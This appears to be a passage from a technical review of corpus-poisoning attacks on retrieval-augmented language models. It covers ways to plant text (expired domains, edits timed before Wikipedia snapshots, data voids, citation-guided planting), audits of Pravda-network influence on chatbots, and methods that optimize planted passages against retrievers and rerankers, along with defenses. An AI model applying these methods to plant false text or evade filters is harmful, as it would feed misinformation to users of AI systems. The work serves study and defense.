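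| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 86% | 72.0% |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 72% | 73.4% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 70% | 80.1% |

GLAD removed 70 to 86 percent of the planted sentences among the 20 candidates. It always discards half of the candidates, so discarding sentences at random would remove about 50 percent. The vocabulary score alone removed only 17 to 27 percent, so it mostly threw out genuine evidence. The vector score alone removed 57 to 78 percent, and adding the vocabulary score to it still improved detection in all four settings.

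A filter can remove more planted sentences than another and still recover less of the lost F1. On RAWFC with Qwen, the vector score alone removed 78 percent of the planted sentences and recovered 42.7 percent of the lost F1, while TrustRAG, an existing filter for RAG systems, removed 72 percent and recovered 72.6 percent. The detection rate doesn't count the genuine sentences that a filter discards, which the verifier needs to learn from. RAGDefender, another existing filter, removed only 27 to 38 percent of the planted sentences and in one setting left F1 lower than with no defense.

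The recovery figures for RAWFC also call for caution because the attack lowered F1 by only about 0.04, so small random differences between runs become large percentages. The value of 138.8 percent means that GLAD's average happened to exceed the clean average, not that poisoning and filtering improved the verifier. The figures for LIAR-RAW are more reliable because the loss was much larger, and they show a substantial but incomplete recovery. On unpoisoned data, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, so an operator could leave it on even without knowing whether an attack is under way.

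Qazi and colleagues generated all the planted sentences with one language model and did not try to make them evade GLAD. An attacker who knew about the filter could borrow vocabulary from the genuine evidence to lower the second score. An attacker could also plant enough similar sentences to form the largest cluster, and GLAD would then treat the planted text as genuine and the real evidence as suspicious.

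## How planted text gets into a corpus

Researchers who test corpus poisoning usually control the corpus, so they can add poisoned passages directly. An outside attacker first has to find a way to add them. Saved copies of Wikipedia, the live web and a company's own documents differ in how an attacker can add text and in how likely someone is to delete that text before a system uses it.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured two of these routes in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They studied training datasets, but retrieval corpora often draw on the same websites and the same copies of Wikipedia.

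### Expired web addresses

Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images, which may have changed since the list was compiled. Some of the domain names expire, and anyone can then buy them and decide what the old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it see different content.

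In 2022, 0.71 percent of the data in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, came from expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01 percent of the images, or about 40,000, for $60 a year in domain costs. Even new lists had this weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for less than $1,000.

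The attack works only if people still download from these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, returned error messages instead of images, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M to make a trained model misclassify a chosen picture, and succeeded for 60 percent of their targets. They searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

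One proposed countermeasure is to publish a hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that a download program can discard files that don't match. Six datasets now publish hashes, and the most widely used download program can check them. But the check also discards images that have been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes.

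Hashes would help even less with a system that searches the live web, because such a system is supposed to pick up new versions of pages. If a local newspaper closes and its domain expires, the next owner can publish false reports at an address that other sites still link to.

### Edits timed just before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues describe a frontrunning attack, in which someone adds false text to a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and instead offers complete copies, called snapshots, on a fixed schedule. For the English edition, the copying starts on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a false sentence is in an article when it is copied, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page ten minutes later. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time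 has little chance of ending up in a snapshot.

The attacker has to predict when the program will reach a particular article. A full run takes nearly a day, and several parallel jobs work through the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady pace. If the last run started at time *t*₀,prev and reached article *i* at *t*ᵢ,prev, the attacker can estimate when a run starting at *t*₀ will reach it:

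$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

For example, if the last run reached an article after seven hours, the next should also reach it after about seven hours. Wikipedia does not publish when each article was copied, but its edit history shows which edits made it into the snapshot, which narrows down the time. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the best estimate Carlini and colleagues could make afterwards.

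An edit made too late misses the snapshot, while one made too early gives editors time to remove it. To estimate how long bad edits last, Carlini and colleagues searched 18 months of edits for comments that editors typically leave when they revert something. About 32 percent of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit. They then calculated the share of articles in which an edit made at time *t̂*ᵢ + *a* would reach the snapshot:

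$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \left(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat{t}_i + a;\, t_i^{\text{high}})\right)\left(1 - \mathbb{1}[\hat{t}_i + a > t_i^{\text{low}}]\right)$$

*D* is the set of articles, and the program copied article *i* at some time between *t*ᵢ^low and *t*ᵢ^high. The first factor is the probability that the edit survives until the latest possible copying time. The second factor is 0 if the edit comes after the earliest possible copying time and 1 otherwise. The best choice of *a* gives 0.065, hence the estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents.

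The estimate uses conservative timing and allows only one attempt per article. But it assumes that Wikipedia would not block the attacker's accounts or limit how fast they edit, and Carlini and colleagues expect such measures to keep a real attacker below 6.5 percent. They also chose *a* with hindsight, and they timed only edits that someone eventually reverted, because making malicious edits themselves would have been unethical. A subtle edit, such as a plausible wrong date, could last much longer than an obvious insult.

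An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question needs to edit only one or two articles, which a rate limit does not prevent. For this attacker, 6.5 percent is more useful as the average chance that a single timed edit succeeds, about one in 15.

Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshot runs are shorter and more regular. Of the 35 other language editions compared, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the highest was 25.3 percent.

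Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to how Wikipedia's snapshots are made. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect 89.5 percent of them from a malicious edit that is reverted within 2.5 hours, the average time for English. Or it could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Editors catch about 50 percent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the delay would leave only a fifth as much vandalism. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that they changed the procedure.

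### False content that stays

Delaying a snapshot helps only if the moderators want to remove false content. In 2021, an assessment commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation found that a group of administrators had controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020. They used it to promote nationalist views and play down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. Every snapshot from those years contained their version, so an attacker in their position would not have needed to time edits to a snapshot.

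Outside material can also enter Wikipedia through its references. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin content in dozens of languages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to these sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Russian-language pages contained 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133.

These numbers don't show that propagandists added the links. Many of the Ukrainian articles document Russian military losses, which the Kremlin is unlikely to want publicized, and editors may have used the sites as a source of local news. Even so, each link can make a Pravda site look more reputable and lead readers and web crawlers to it.

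### Company documents

Strangers usually can't edit a company's internal documents, but they can send it text. A system that answers employees' questions may search emails, support tickets and job applications. The CV with a hidden instruction that David C describes would arrive this way, as could a CV with a false statement. Employees could also plant text, since someone with access to one shared folder can influence the answers colleagues in other departments receive.

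An outsider can rarely see which documents such a system retrieves, so the attack is harder to test than one on the public web. But a company may have only one document about a particular product or procedure, so a planted document has little competition.

### Data voids

A planted web page is also more likely to be retrieved when few other pages cover its topic. Suppose a system passes the five highest-ranked pages to its language model. If 200 pages discuss a famous bridge, a planted page must outrank at least 196 of them to be included. If only two pages mention the Harrow Street bridge, almost any planted page about it will be included, and three planted pages would outnumber the genuine ones. Golebiewski and boyd, who studied the problem in search engines, call a topic with so few reliable pages a data void.

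In a data void, the language model probably also learned little about the topic in training, so it has little to compare with the planted page. An attacker can create a void by inventing an event. News organizations rarely debunk a false claim before it has spread, so at first the attacker's pages are the only ones about the event.

### Citations that show where to plant text

Many chatbots that search the web cite their sources so readers can check the answers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The RAG Paradox*, point out that these citations also help attackers. An attacker can ask a chatbot about a topic, see which sites it cites and plant text on those where anyone can post, such as LinkedIn or Reddit. This requires no access to the retriever and no knowledge of what users will ask.

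Choi and colleagues used a language model to write false versions of existing documents. These contradicted the originals but kept much of their vocabulary, so that keyword retrievers would still find them. To test this on ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers, they published false pages about fictional people and rare animal species. They asked five questions about each subject, and both systems had answered all of them correctly before the attack.

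| Subjects | System | Planted text retrieved (%) | Correct answers after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional people | ChatGPT | 99 | 5 |
| Fictional people | Perplexity | 99 | 35 |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20 | 85 |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40 | 85 |

The fictional people were complete data voids, because the researchers had written both the original pages and the false ones. The attack did much less damage when the topic was rare species, which had some independent coverage.

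Some of that damage was also milder than a false answer. When asked about the snout of a Japanese frog, Perplexity said that some sources described it as pointed and others as blunt. This counts as a loss of accuracy, but an attacker who wanted the answer "blunt" would have failed. The systems were prompted to compare sources and explain contradictions, which probably made such replies more likely.

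Choi and colleagues also poisoned randomly chosen documents in offline copies of two question-answering datasets. Accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percent with most retrievers, but the largest drop was nearly 21 percent.

Hiding the citations would probably do little to stop such attacks, since anyone can guess that a chatbot searches Wikipedia and Reddit. It would also take away the reader's best chance of noticing that an answer depends on a single unknown page.

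### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim that planted pages already influence chatbots comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, described the Pravda network as 150 sites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them (one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month), so NewsGuard concluded that the network's real audience was AI systems.

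NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the false claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and 18.22 percent did neither. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not banned the social media platform Truth Social, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact when asked why he had.

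Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found that chatbots supported false claims at less than a sixth of NewsGuard's rate. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times per chatbot in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim.

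Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used it to support a false claim. Most of the others described the claim as unverified or linked it to disinformation, while about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports". The citations depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
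|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that news media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found only on pro-Kremlin sites | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda sites when they find little else, and that data voids explain this better than a successful campaign to manipulate AI. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure claims, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair. NewsGuard counted debunked claims separately, but it counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious.

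The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. The chatbots and dates also differed, and NewsGuard's report may by then have helped supply the missing coverage. In an informal test described by UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

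The two audits are much closer on how often chatbots linked to the planted pages. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of 450 answers (12 percent) linked to false Pravda stories, compared with 8 percent in the later audit. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 did so without linking to a Pravda story. In those cases, the chatbots may have taken the claim from another site, their training data or the question itself. The 33 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how well the network poisons search results.

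Data voids and deliberate planting are also compatible explanations. A void explains why a false page has no competition, but someone still has to publish the page. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them. Both audits collected many answers, but one covers only 15 claims and the other only 13 questions.

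### Larger audits in 2026

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, asked five leading models 6,000 automatically generated questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10 percent of the answers agreed with it. The rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news about Ukraine.

Audits that choose harder topics find higher rates. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI found that each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of its 128 answers. This rate applies to topics chosen for their lack of coverage, not to ordinary use, and it includes claims that are contested but not necessarily false.

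The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims spread by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organization under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), citing The Observer, reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims and 52 percent explicitly refuted them. In one case, a Mistral model confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and cited the foundation.

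AI assistants also cite state-linked sources on topics where there is no data void. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analyzed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where other pages were available.

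The answers were generally factual, so these rates measure exposure to such sources, not successful attacks. Exposure did not rise before the election, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants select sources. Most of the hostile citations led to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly, and only 1 percent led to the Pravda network.

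## Making a poisoned passage rank high enough to be retrieved

To reach the retriever's top *k*, a planted passage must outscore all but *k* − 1 of the genuine passages. An outside attacker usually can't see the corpus to work out what score that takes, so most attacks make the passage's score as high as possible.

To attack a set of questions *Q* with one passage, the attacker maximizes the average score:

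$$\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(a) = \bar{q}^{\,\top} E_P(a), \qquad \bar{q} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E_Q(q)$$

The two sides are equal because a sum of dot products with the same vector is the dot product with the sum. The attacker therefore has only one target, the average question vector, however many questions there are. But a high average score doesn't guarantee that the passage will be retrieved for any particular question.

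Suppose vectors have two numbers instead of 768. Questions about basketball have the vector (1, 0), questions about plants have (0, 1), and the best genuine passage for each scores 0.9. A planted passage whose vector has length 1 and points halfway between the two scores 0.71 for both, so it ranks below the best genuine passage each time. The attacker could plant a separate passage for each group of questions, or look for a single text with a longer vector. A halfway vector of length 2 scores 1.41 for both groups, but only if the retriever uses the dot product. Many retrievers instead use cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the vectors and so compares only their directions.

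### Gibberish that matches many questions

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) sorted the training questions from Natural Questions into clusters of nearby vectors and planted one 50-token passage for each cluster. To write each passage, their program starts from a random passage in the corpus and replaces one token at a time. It uses HotFlip's gradient approximation to shortlist replacements, measures how much each one changes the passage's similarity to the cluster's questions, and keeps the one that raises it most. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters and, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out, a complete training set of questions. The passages then have to be retrieved for questions the attacker has never seen.

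After 5,000 steps, little of the text is readable. A passage for basketball questions contains "rookie", "bulls" and "russell" among unrelated words such as "bracelet" and "cinematography". The table shows the percentage of unseen test questions for which the retriever returned at least one planted passage in its top 20. Zhong and colleagues call this the attack success rate, although it measures only retrieval.

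| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained without labeled questions | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, trained further on search queries | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

In the best-known result of this work, Zhong and colleagues took the 50 passages they had made for Natural Questions and added them to corpora from other fields. At least one appeared in the top 20 for 94.1 percent of questions about finance, 97.2 percent of questions from the forum Quora and 97.9 percent of FEVER's claims. The rate was lower for scientific papers (76.1 percent) and for a collection of arguments (69.6 percent). These figures are for the first version of Contriever, by far the easiest target in the table. With 500 planted passages, though, each of the other retrievers in the table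 also returned one for at least half of the Natural Questions test set.

Contriever was such an easy target mainly because it scores passages by dot product, which favors longer vectors, and the gibberish passages had much longer vectors than ordinary Wikipedia passages. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of all passage vectors, the attack's success rate with 50 passages fell from 99.4 to 0.6 percent, while the retriever's accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 56.7 to 53.4 percent. The passages also worked only on the model they were made for. Those made for the first version of Contriever succeeded against the second less than 0.5 percent of the time, and never against the keyword formula BM25.

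Gibberish can push a genuine passage out of the top *k*, but it rarely makes a language model give a particular wrong answer, because it contains no answer. The same is true of Zou and colleagues' bare copies of questions. To spread a message, the attacker has to keep part of the passage fixed, which leaves less text to optimize. When Zhong and colleagues included a fixed false sentence about the government poisoning people with chemtrails, the retrieval success rate fell from 84.2 to 11.7 percent for one passage and from 98.1 to 59.6 percent for ten.

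An optimized nonsense prefix can also make a language model less likely to give the attacker's answer. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of PoisonedRAG. One puts the question in front of a false statement, and the other uses a gradient-optimized prefix instead. Passages with the optimized prefix filled 96 percent of the retrieved slots, compared with 91 percent for passages that began with the question. But Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer to 44.2 percent of the questions with the optimized prefix, compared with 72.6 percent with the other version. Two other language models gave it about equally often with both versions.

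### How bad it can get

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) measured the worst case for nine retrievers while always keeping the attacker's message intact. Each planted passage begins with the message and ends with a 100-token trigger. The attack, GASLITE, optimizes this trigger using the retriever's parameters. It averages the gradient over many slightly altered triggers to make the approximation more reliable, and replaces several tokens in each round. It also discards any token sequence that would change when converted to text and back, because a retriever may split the planted text into different tokens from the ones the attacker optimized. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this mismatch was the main reason why Zhong and colleagues' method sometimes did worse than simply repeating the question.

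The GASLITE experiments used MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million web passages and real Bing queries. When the attacker knew the question, a single planted passage ranked first for every question on all nine retrievers. When the attacker knew only the topic, such as Harry Potter, ten passages were enough to appear in the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions on six of the nine. When the attacker targeted all possible questions, even 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5 to 20 percent of questions on most retrievers.

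A better program for finding attack text would not improve these results much. Ben-Tov and Sharif also simulated an ideal attack by inserting the average question vectors directly into the index, although there may be no text that produces them. On questions about one topic, GASLITE achieved most of the ideal attack's success. The remaining differences between retrievers therefore come mostly from how they arrange their vectors. Retrievers that use the dot product were generally easier to attack, and Contriever, a common choice in earlier studies, was unusually vulnerable. Among retrievers that use cosine similarity, the more vulnerable ones tended to give unrelated texts similar vectors. These are correlations, and Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test whether changing either property would make a retriever safer.

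One of their experiments used advertisements for a phone brand that did not exist. Ten ordinary advertisements never appeared in the top ten results for unseen questions from phone buyers. With optimized triggers added, the brand appeared for 76.2 percent of the questions, about as often as the iPhone (75.0 percent), which the corpus mentions in about 115,000 passages.

### Attacks without the retriever's parameters

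The simplest black-box method is to put the expected question into the passage, as PoisonedRAG does. The copied question helps because a text is usually similar to itself, but the rest of the passage moves its vector away from the question's. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-question test, the attacker's message alone never reached the top ten. Filling the trigger, the text added to raise the passage's rank, with the question put the passage in the top ten for 31 to 96 percent of questions, depending on the retriever. The method failed for unseen questions on a topic, except on Contriever.

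Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, found that repeating the question makes a passage much more likely to be retrieved. They placed one, two or three copies of each question before a random, unrelated passage. With the retriever BGE-base, the passage reached the top five for 1.6 percent of questions with one copy, 28.5 percent with two and 42.9 percent with three. A false answer on the right topic is easier to get retrieved than random text, so one copy of the question is more effective in PoisonedRAG than these figures suggest.

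An attacker can do better with access to the embedding model, the model that turns texts into vectors. Several companies sell this as an online service, so anyone can submit a text and receive its vector. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper from the 2026 USENIX Security conference, used such a service to find a short prefix for each planted text. Their program samples thousands of random prefixes and computes how similar each makes the planted text to the question. It then raises the probability of the tokens that appear in the best ones:

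$$p_i^{(t+1)}(v) = (1-\alpha)\, p_i^{(t)}(v) + \alpha\, \hat{p}_i(v)$$

Here *p_i*(*v*) is the probability of choosing token *v* at position *i*, and *p̂_i*(*v*) is the share of the best prefixes that have *v* at that position. The constant α sets how quickly *p_i* moves toward *p̂_i*. After a few dozen rounds, most of the probability is on tokens that help the passage rank high. With OpenAI's small embedding model, the search cost $0.21 per question.

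Chang and colleagues tested 100 questions on each of 11 corpora and planted a single text per question. The text never reached the top five without a prefix, but a prefix of five to ten tokens put it there almost every time on seven of the corpora, including FEVER. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the prefix had to be about 15 tokens long for the text to reach the top five more than 80 percent of the time. Repeating the question was much less reliable and succeeded only about 20 percent of the time on ArguAna.

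A false statement that answers the question may be retrieved without a prefix because it already resembles the question, as often happened in Zou and colleagues' tests. Chang and colleagues' result without a prefix does not contradict this, because they planted a prompt injection that was unrelated to the questions.

Corpus size made no visible difference in these tests. The attack's success depended more on how closely genuine documents matched the question, which Chang and colleagues measured as the similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine document. On MS MARCO, this similarity was as high as 0.82 for questions where the attack failed, compared with an average of 0.75 where it succeeded. A question with many good answers in the corpus is therefore harder to attack, which fits the argument about data voids.

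The attacker also has to know, or guess, which embedding model the system uses. On a set of finance questions, prefixes made for a small Qwen model worked only 10 percent of the time on OpenAI's model. Prefixes made for OpenAI's model worked 74 percent of the time on average across eight models.

### Documents cut into pieces

Most RAG systems split long documents into chunks before indexing them. The retriever then scores the chunks, so a high score for the whole document no longer helps the attacker. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measure the loss with the Signal Retention Rate, which divides the similarity of the best chunk by the similarity of the whole document:

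$$\mathrm{SRR} = \frac{\max_{c \in \phi(D)} s(q, c)}{s(q, D)}$$

*D* is the planted document, φ(*D*) is the set of chunks the system splits it into, and *s* is the retriever's similarity score. A value near 1 means at least one chunk matches the question about as well as the whole document does.

Suppose an attacker plants a document falsely claiming that the Harrow Street bridge opened in 1948, and it scores 0.80 for similarity to a question about the opening date. The system cuts it into three chunks. One names the bridge but doesn't mention its opening and scores 0.26. Another describes a ceremony without naming the bridge and scores 0.24, and the last gives the year with no subject and scores 0.15. The Signal Retention Rate is the best chunk's score divided by the whole document's, which is 0.26 / 0.80, or about 0.33. A genuine newspaper passage that scores 0.55 would rank below the whole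 document but above every chunk. If the attacker instead writes each chunk so that it names the bridge and gives the false date, the best one might score 0.66, for a rate of about 0.83.

Nie and colleagues computed the rate for 100 documents on Natural Questions. With 128-character chunks, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG, 0.34 for Choi and colleagues' attack and 0.30 for Joint-GCG, which optimizes a text against the retriever and the language model together. With 512-character chunks, the medians were about 0.7. They report that a reranker reliably selects a chunk only if its rate is at least 0.70, and that every document from these three attacks was below that threshold at 128 characters.

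The low medians overstate the protection that chunking gives in practice. A chunk of 128 characters holds only about 20 words, and a planted passage shorter than the chunk size may not be cut at all. Cutting alone also doesn't seem to explain PoisonedRAG's drop to 0.32. Its passages begin with the question, and questions in this dataset average about nine words, so the first chunk should contain the whole question and still match it well.

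Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages were often retrieved in a real application, even after chunking. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat program that answers questions from a user's documents, with its default settings, and inserted ten GASLITE passages at random places in the first book. When the program split the text into chunks, it often merged these passages with the surrounding story. Even so, at least one reached the language model for 65 percent of 20 questions about Harry, and 35 percent of the answers turned negative toward him. When they planted the same message without triggers, it reached the model for 5 percent of questions and changed no answers. The passages had been optimized for the program's retriever, but with different questions and a different corpus.

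### What a reranker removes

A reranker processes the question and a passage together, so it has a better chance of recognizing a passage that repeats the question without answering it, but ready-made rerankers do this poorly. When Tamber and Lin put three copies of a question in front of a random passage, four rerankers placed the passage among the top five for 43 to 61 percent of questions, even though it was competing with the 100 best passages from BM25. GPT-4o never rated such a passage highly relevant.

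Yang and colleagues obtained much better protection by fine-tuning a reranker on 1,000 examples, none of them from an attack. They planted five passages for each of 500 questions from Natural Questions. After the retriever fetched 100 candidates, they appended the question to each one so that planted passages no longer gained an advantage from containing it. The reranker then chose five candidates for the language model. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for Llama 3 8B with MiniLM, a small reranker.

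| Planted text | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to give the false answer | 67.2 | 2.4 |
| False text without the question | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| PoisonedRAG, question in front | 72.6 | 34.8 |
| PoisonedRAG, optimized prefix | 44.2 | 15.8 |
| CorruptRAG-AS, which calls the true answer outdated | 85.8 | 3.0 |
| CorruptRAG-AK, the same idea in more fluent text | 85.0 | 27.2 |

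The reranker also raised accuracy under the simpler PoisonedRAG attack from 8.8 to 28.6 percent. The same system scored 37.4 percent without an attack.

Yang and colleagues did not test the appended question separately from the training, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The appended question may account for much of the protection by making copied questions less useful. False text alone, the only attack without a copied question, weakened the least, from 37.0 to 27.6 percent. Tamber and Lin's results also suggest this, since copied questions easily fooled ready-made rerankers. An operator who installs a reranker without appending the question may therefore get much less protection than the table suggests.

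### Attacks designed for the reranker

The older attacks in the table were designed to get past a retriever, so their failure is weak evidence of how an attacker who expects a reranker would fare. Yang and colleagues designed two attacks with a reranker in mind. In the first, P²A, a language model writes a short, fluent, on-topic passage that states the false answer directly, and the attacker puts the question in front of it. The attacker needs no access to any part of the target system. P²A succeeded on 63.0 percent of the Natural Questions items with the reranker and 91.8 percent without it.

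The second attack, P³A, also requires the reranker's parameters. It changes a few characters in each passage, about 1 percent of the text, to raise the reranker's score without altering the false answer. This raised the success rate to 72.2 percent. Yang and colleagues describe the passages as natural and readable, but their published examples contain stray brackets and missing letters that a human editor would notice. The attacker may not need the exact reranker. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page, passages optimized for MiniLM succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against MiniLM and 65.8 percent against another reranker, ELECTRA.

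The two attacks recovered better on some datasets than on others. On MS MARCO, P²A succeeded for 40.6 percent of questions and P³A for 53.0 percent. The number of candidates also matters, because a longer list gives the reranker more genuine passages to choose from. P²A's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 63.0 to 76.4 percent when the retriever passed on 40 candidates instead of 100.

Nie and colleagues report an even larger recovery in a pipeline that both cuts documents into chunks and reranks them. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, adding these steps reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 88.2 to 13.3 percent and Joint-GCG's from 94.3 to 32.2 percent. The success rate of their own attack, CRCP, fell only from 92.8 to 92.2 percent. CRCP optimizes a planted document for several chunk sizes at once and randomly shifts the chunk boundaries, so that each chunk can work on its own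 wherever the system cuts. It also raises each chunk's reranker score. With chunks of 128 characters, CRCP's median Signal Retention Rate was 0.81.

CRCP's attacker doesn't need to know the target's parameters or chunk settings, but does need either an open reranker with a similar design or a way to get scores from a reranker. The attack was weaker against late chunking, in which the system processes the whole document before dividing the resulting vectors into chunks, so that each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text. With late chunking and 128-character chunks, the attack's success rate fell to between 70 and 77 percent.

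The paper calls the reranker score the most important part of CRCP's optimization, but its table shows that removing the part that keeps each chunk coherent lowers the success rate more. With GPT-4o, the rate fell from 92.2 percent to 55.8 percent without the reranker score and to 43.4 percent without the coherence part.

Chang and colleagues' evaluation covers more corpora and embedding models than either of these papers, and it allows the attacker only one planted text per question. But they did not test rerankers or hybrid search, which combines vectors with keywords, so their retrieval rates of nearly 100 percent apply to systems that send the retriever's top five results straight to the language model. A reranker might well reject their prefixes, which are strings of loosely related tokens. In Yang and colleagues' test, the version of PoisonedRAG with an optimized prefix fell to 15.8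 percent, less than half the rate of the version that repeats the question.

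## Making a question-answering model give the attacker's answer

A language model may ignore a retrieved false passage because other passages contradict it or because the model learned the correct answer in training. The attacker's text therefore has to change the model's answer as well as be retrieved.

The simplest method is to have a language model write a plausible false text and plant it unchanged. Zou and colleagues tested this as a baseline for PoisonedRAG and linked it to earlier work on disinformation, including a 2023 paper by Pan and others on the risk of "misinformation pollution" from language models. With five such texts per question, the system gave the attacker's answer to all 100 questions from HotpotQA but 57 percent of those from MS MARCO. Retrieval probably explains most of the difference, since the retriever returned 99 percent of the planted texts on HotpotQA and 36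 percent on MS MARCO.

### Two conditions for one passage

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses *M* questions *Q_i* and a false answer *R_i* for each. The goal is to find the set Γ of planted passages that produces the most false answers:

$$\max_{\Gamma} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i,\, E_k(Q_i;\, D \cup \Gamma)\big) = R_i\right]$$

*D* is the genuine corpus, and *E_k* is the set of *k* passages that the retriever returns from the genuine and planted texts combined. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

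The attacker can't solve this problem directly without the language model's parameters, which many companies keep secret. Even with them, calculating gradients through a large model that generates one token at a time would take a lot of computation, and text tuned to one model might fail on another.

Zou and colleagues replace the problem with two simpler conditions that each passage must meet. The retrieval condition requires the passage to be among the top *k* retrieved. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when the passage is its only context. A passage that fails alone will probably also fail alongside contradicting evidence, but the generation condition doesn't test whether a passage that works alone would still work alongside such evidence.

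The two conditions can conflict. The retriever returned all the bare copies of questions, but they rarely changed an answer. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text, *P* = *S* ⊕ *I*, where *S* gets the passage retrieved and *I* changes the answer.

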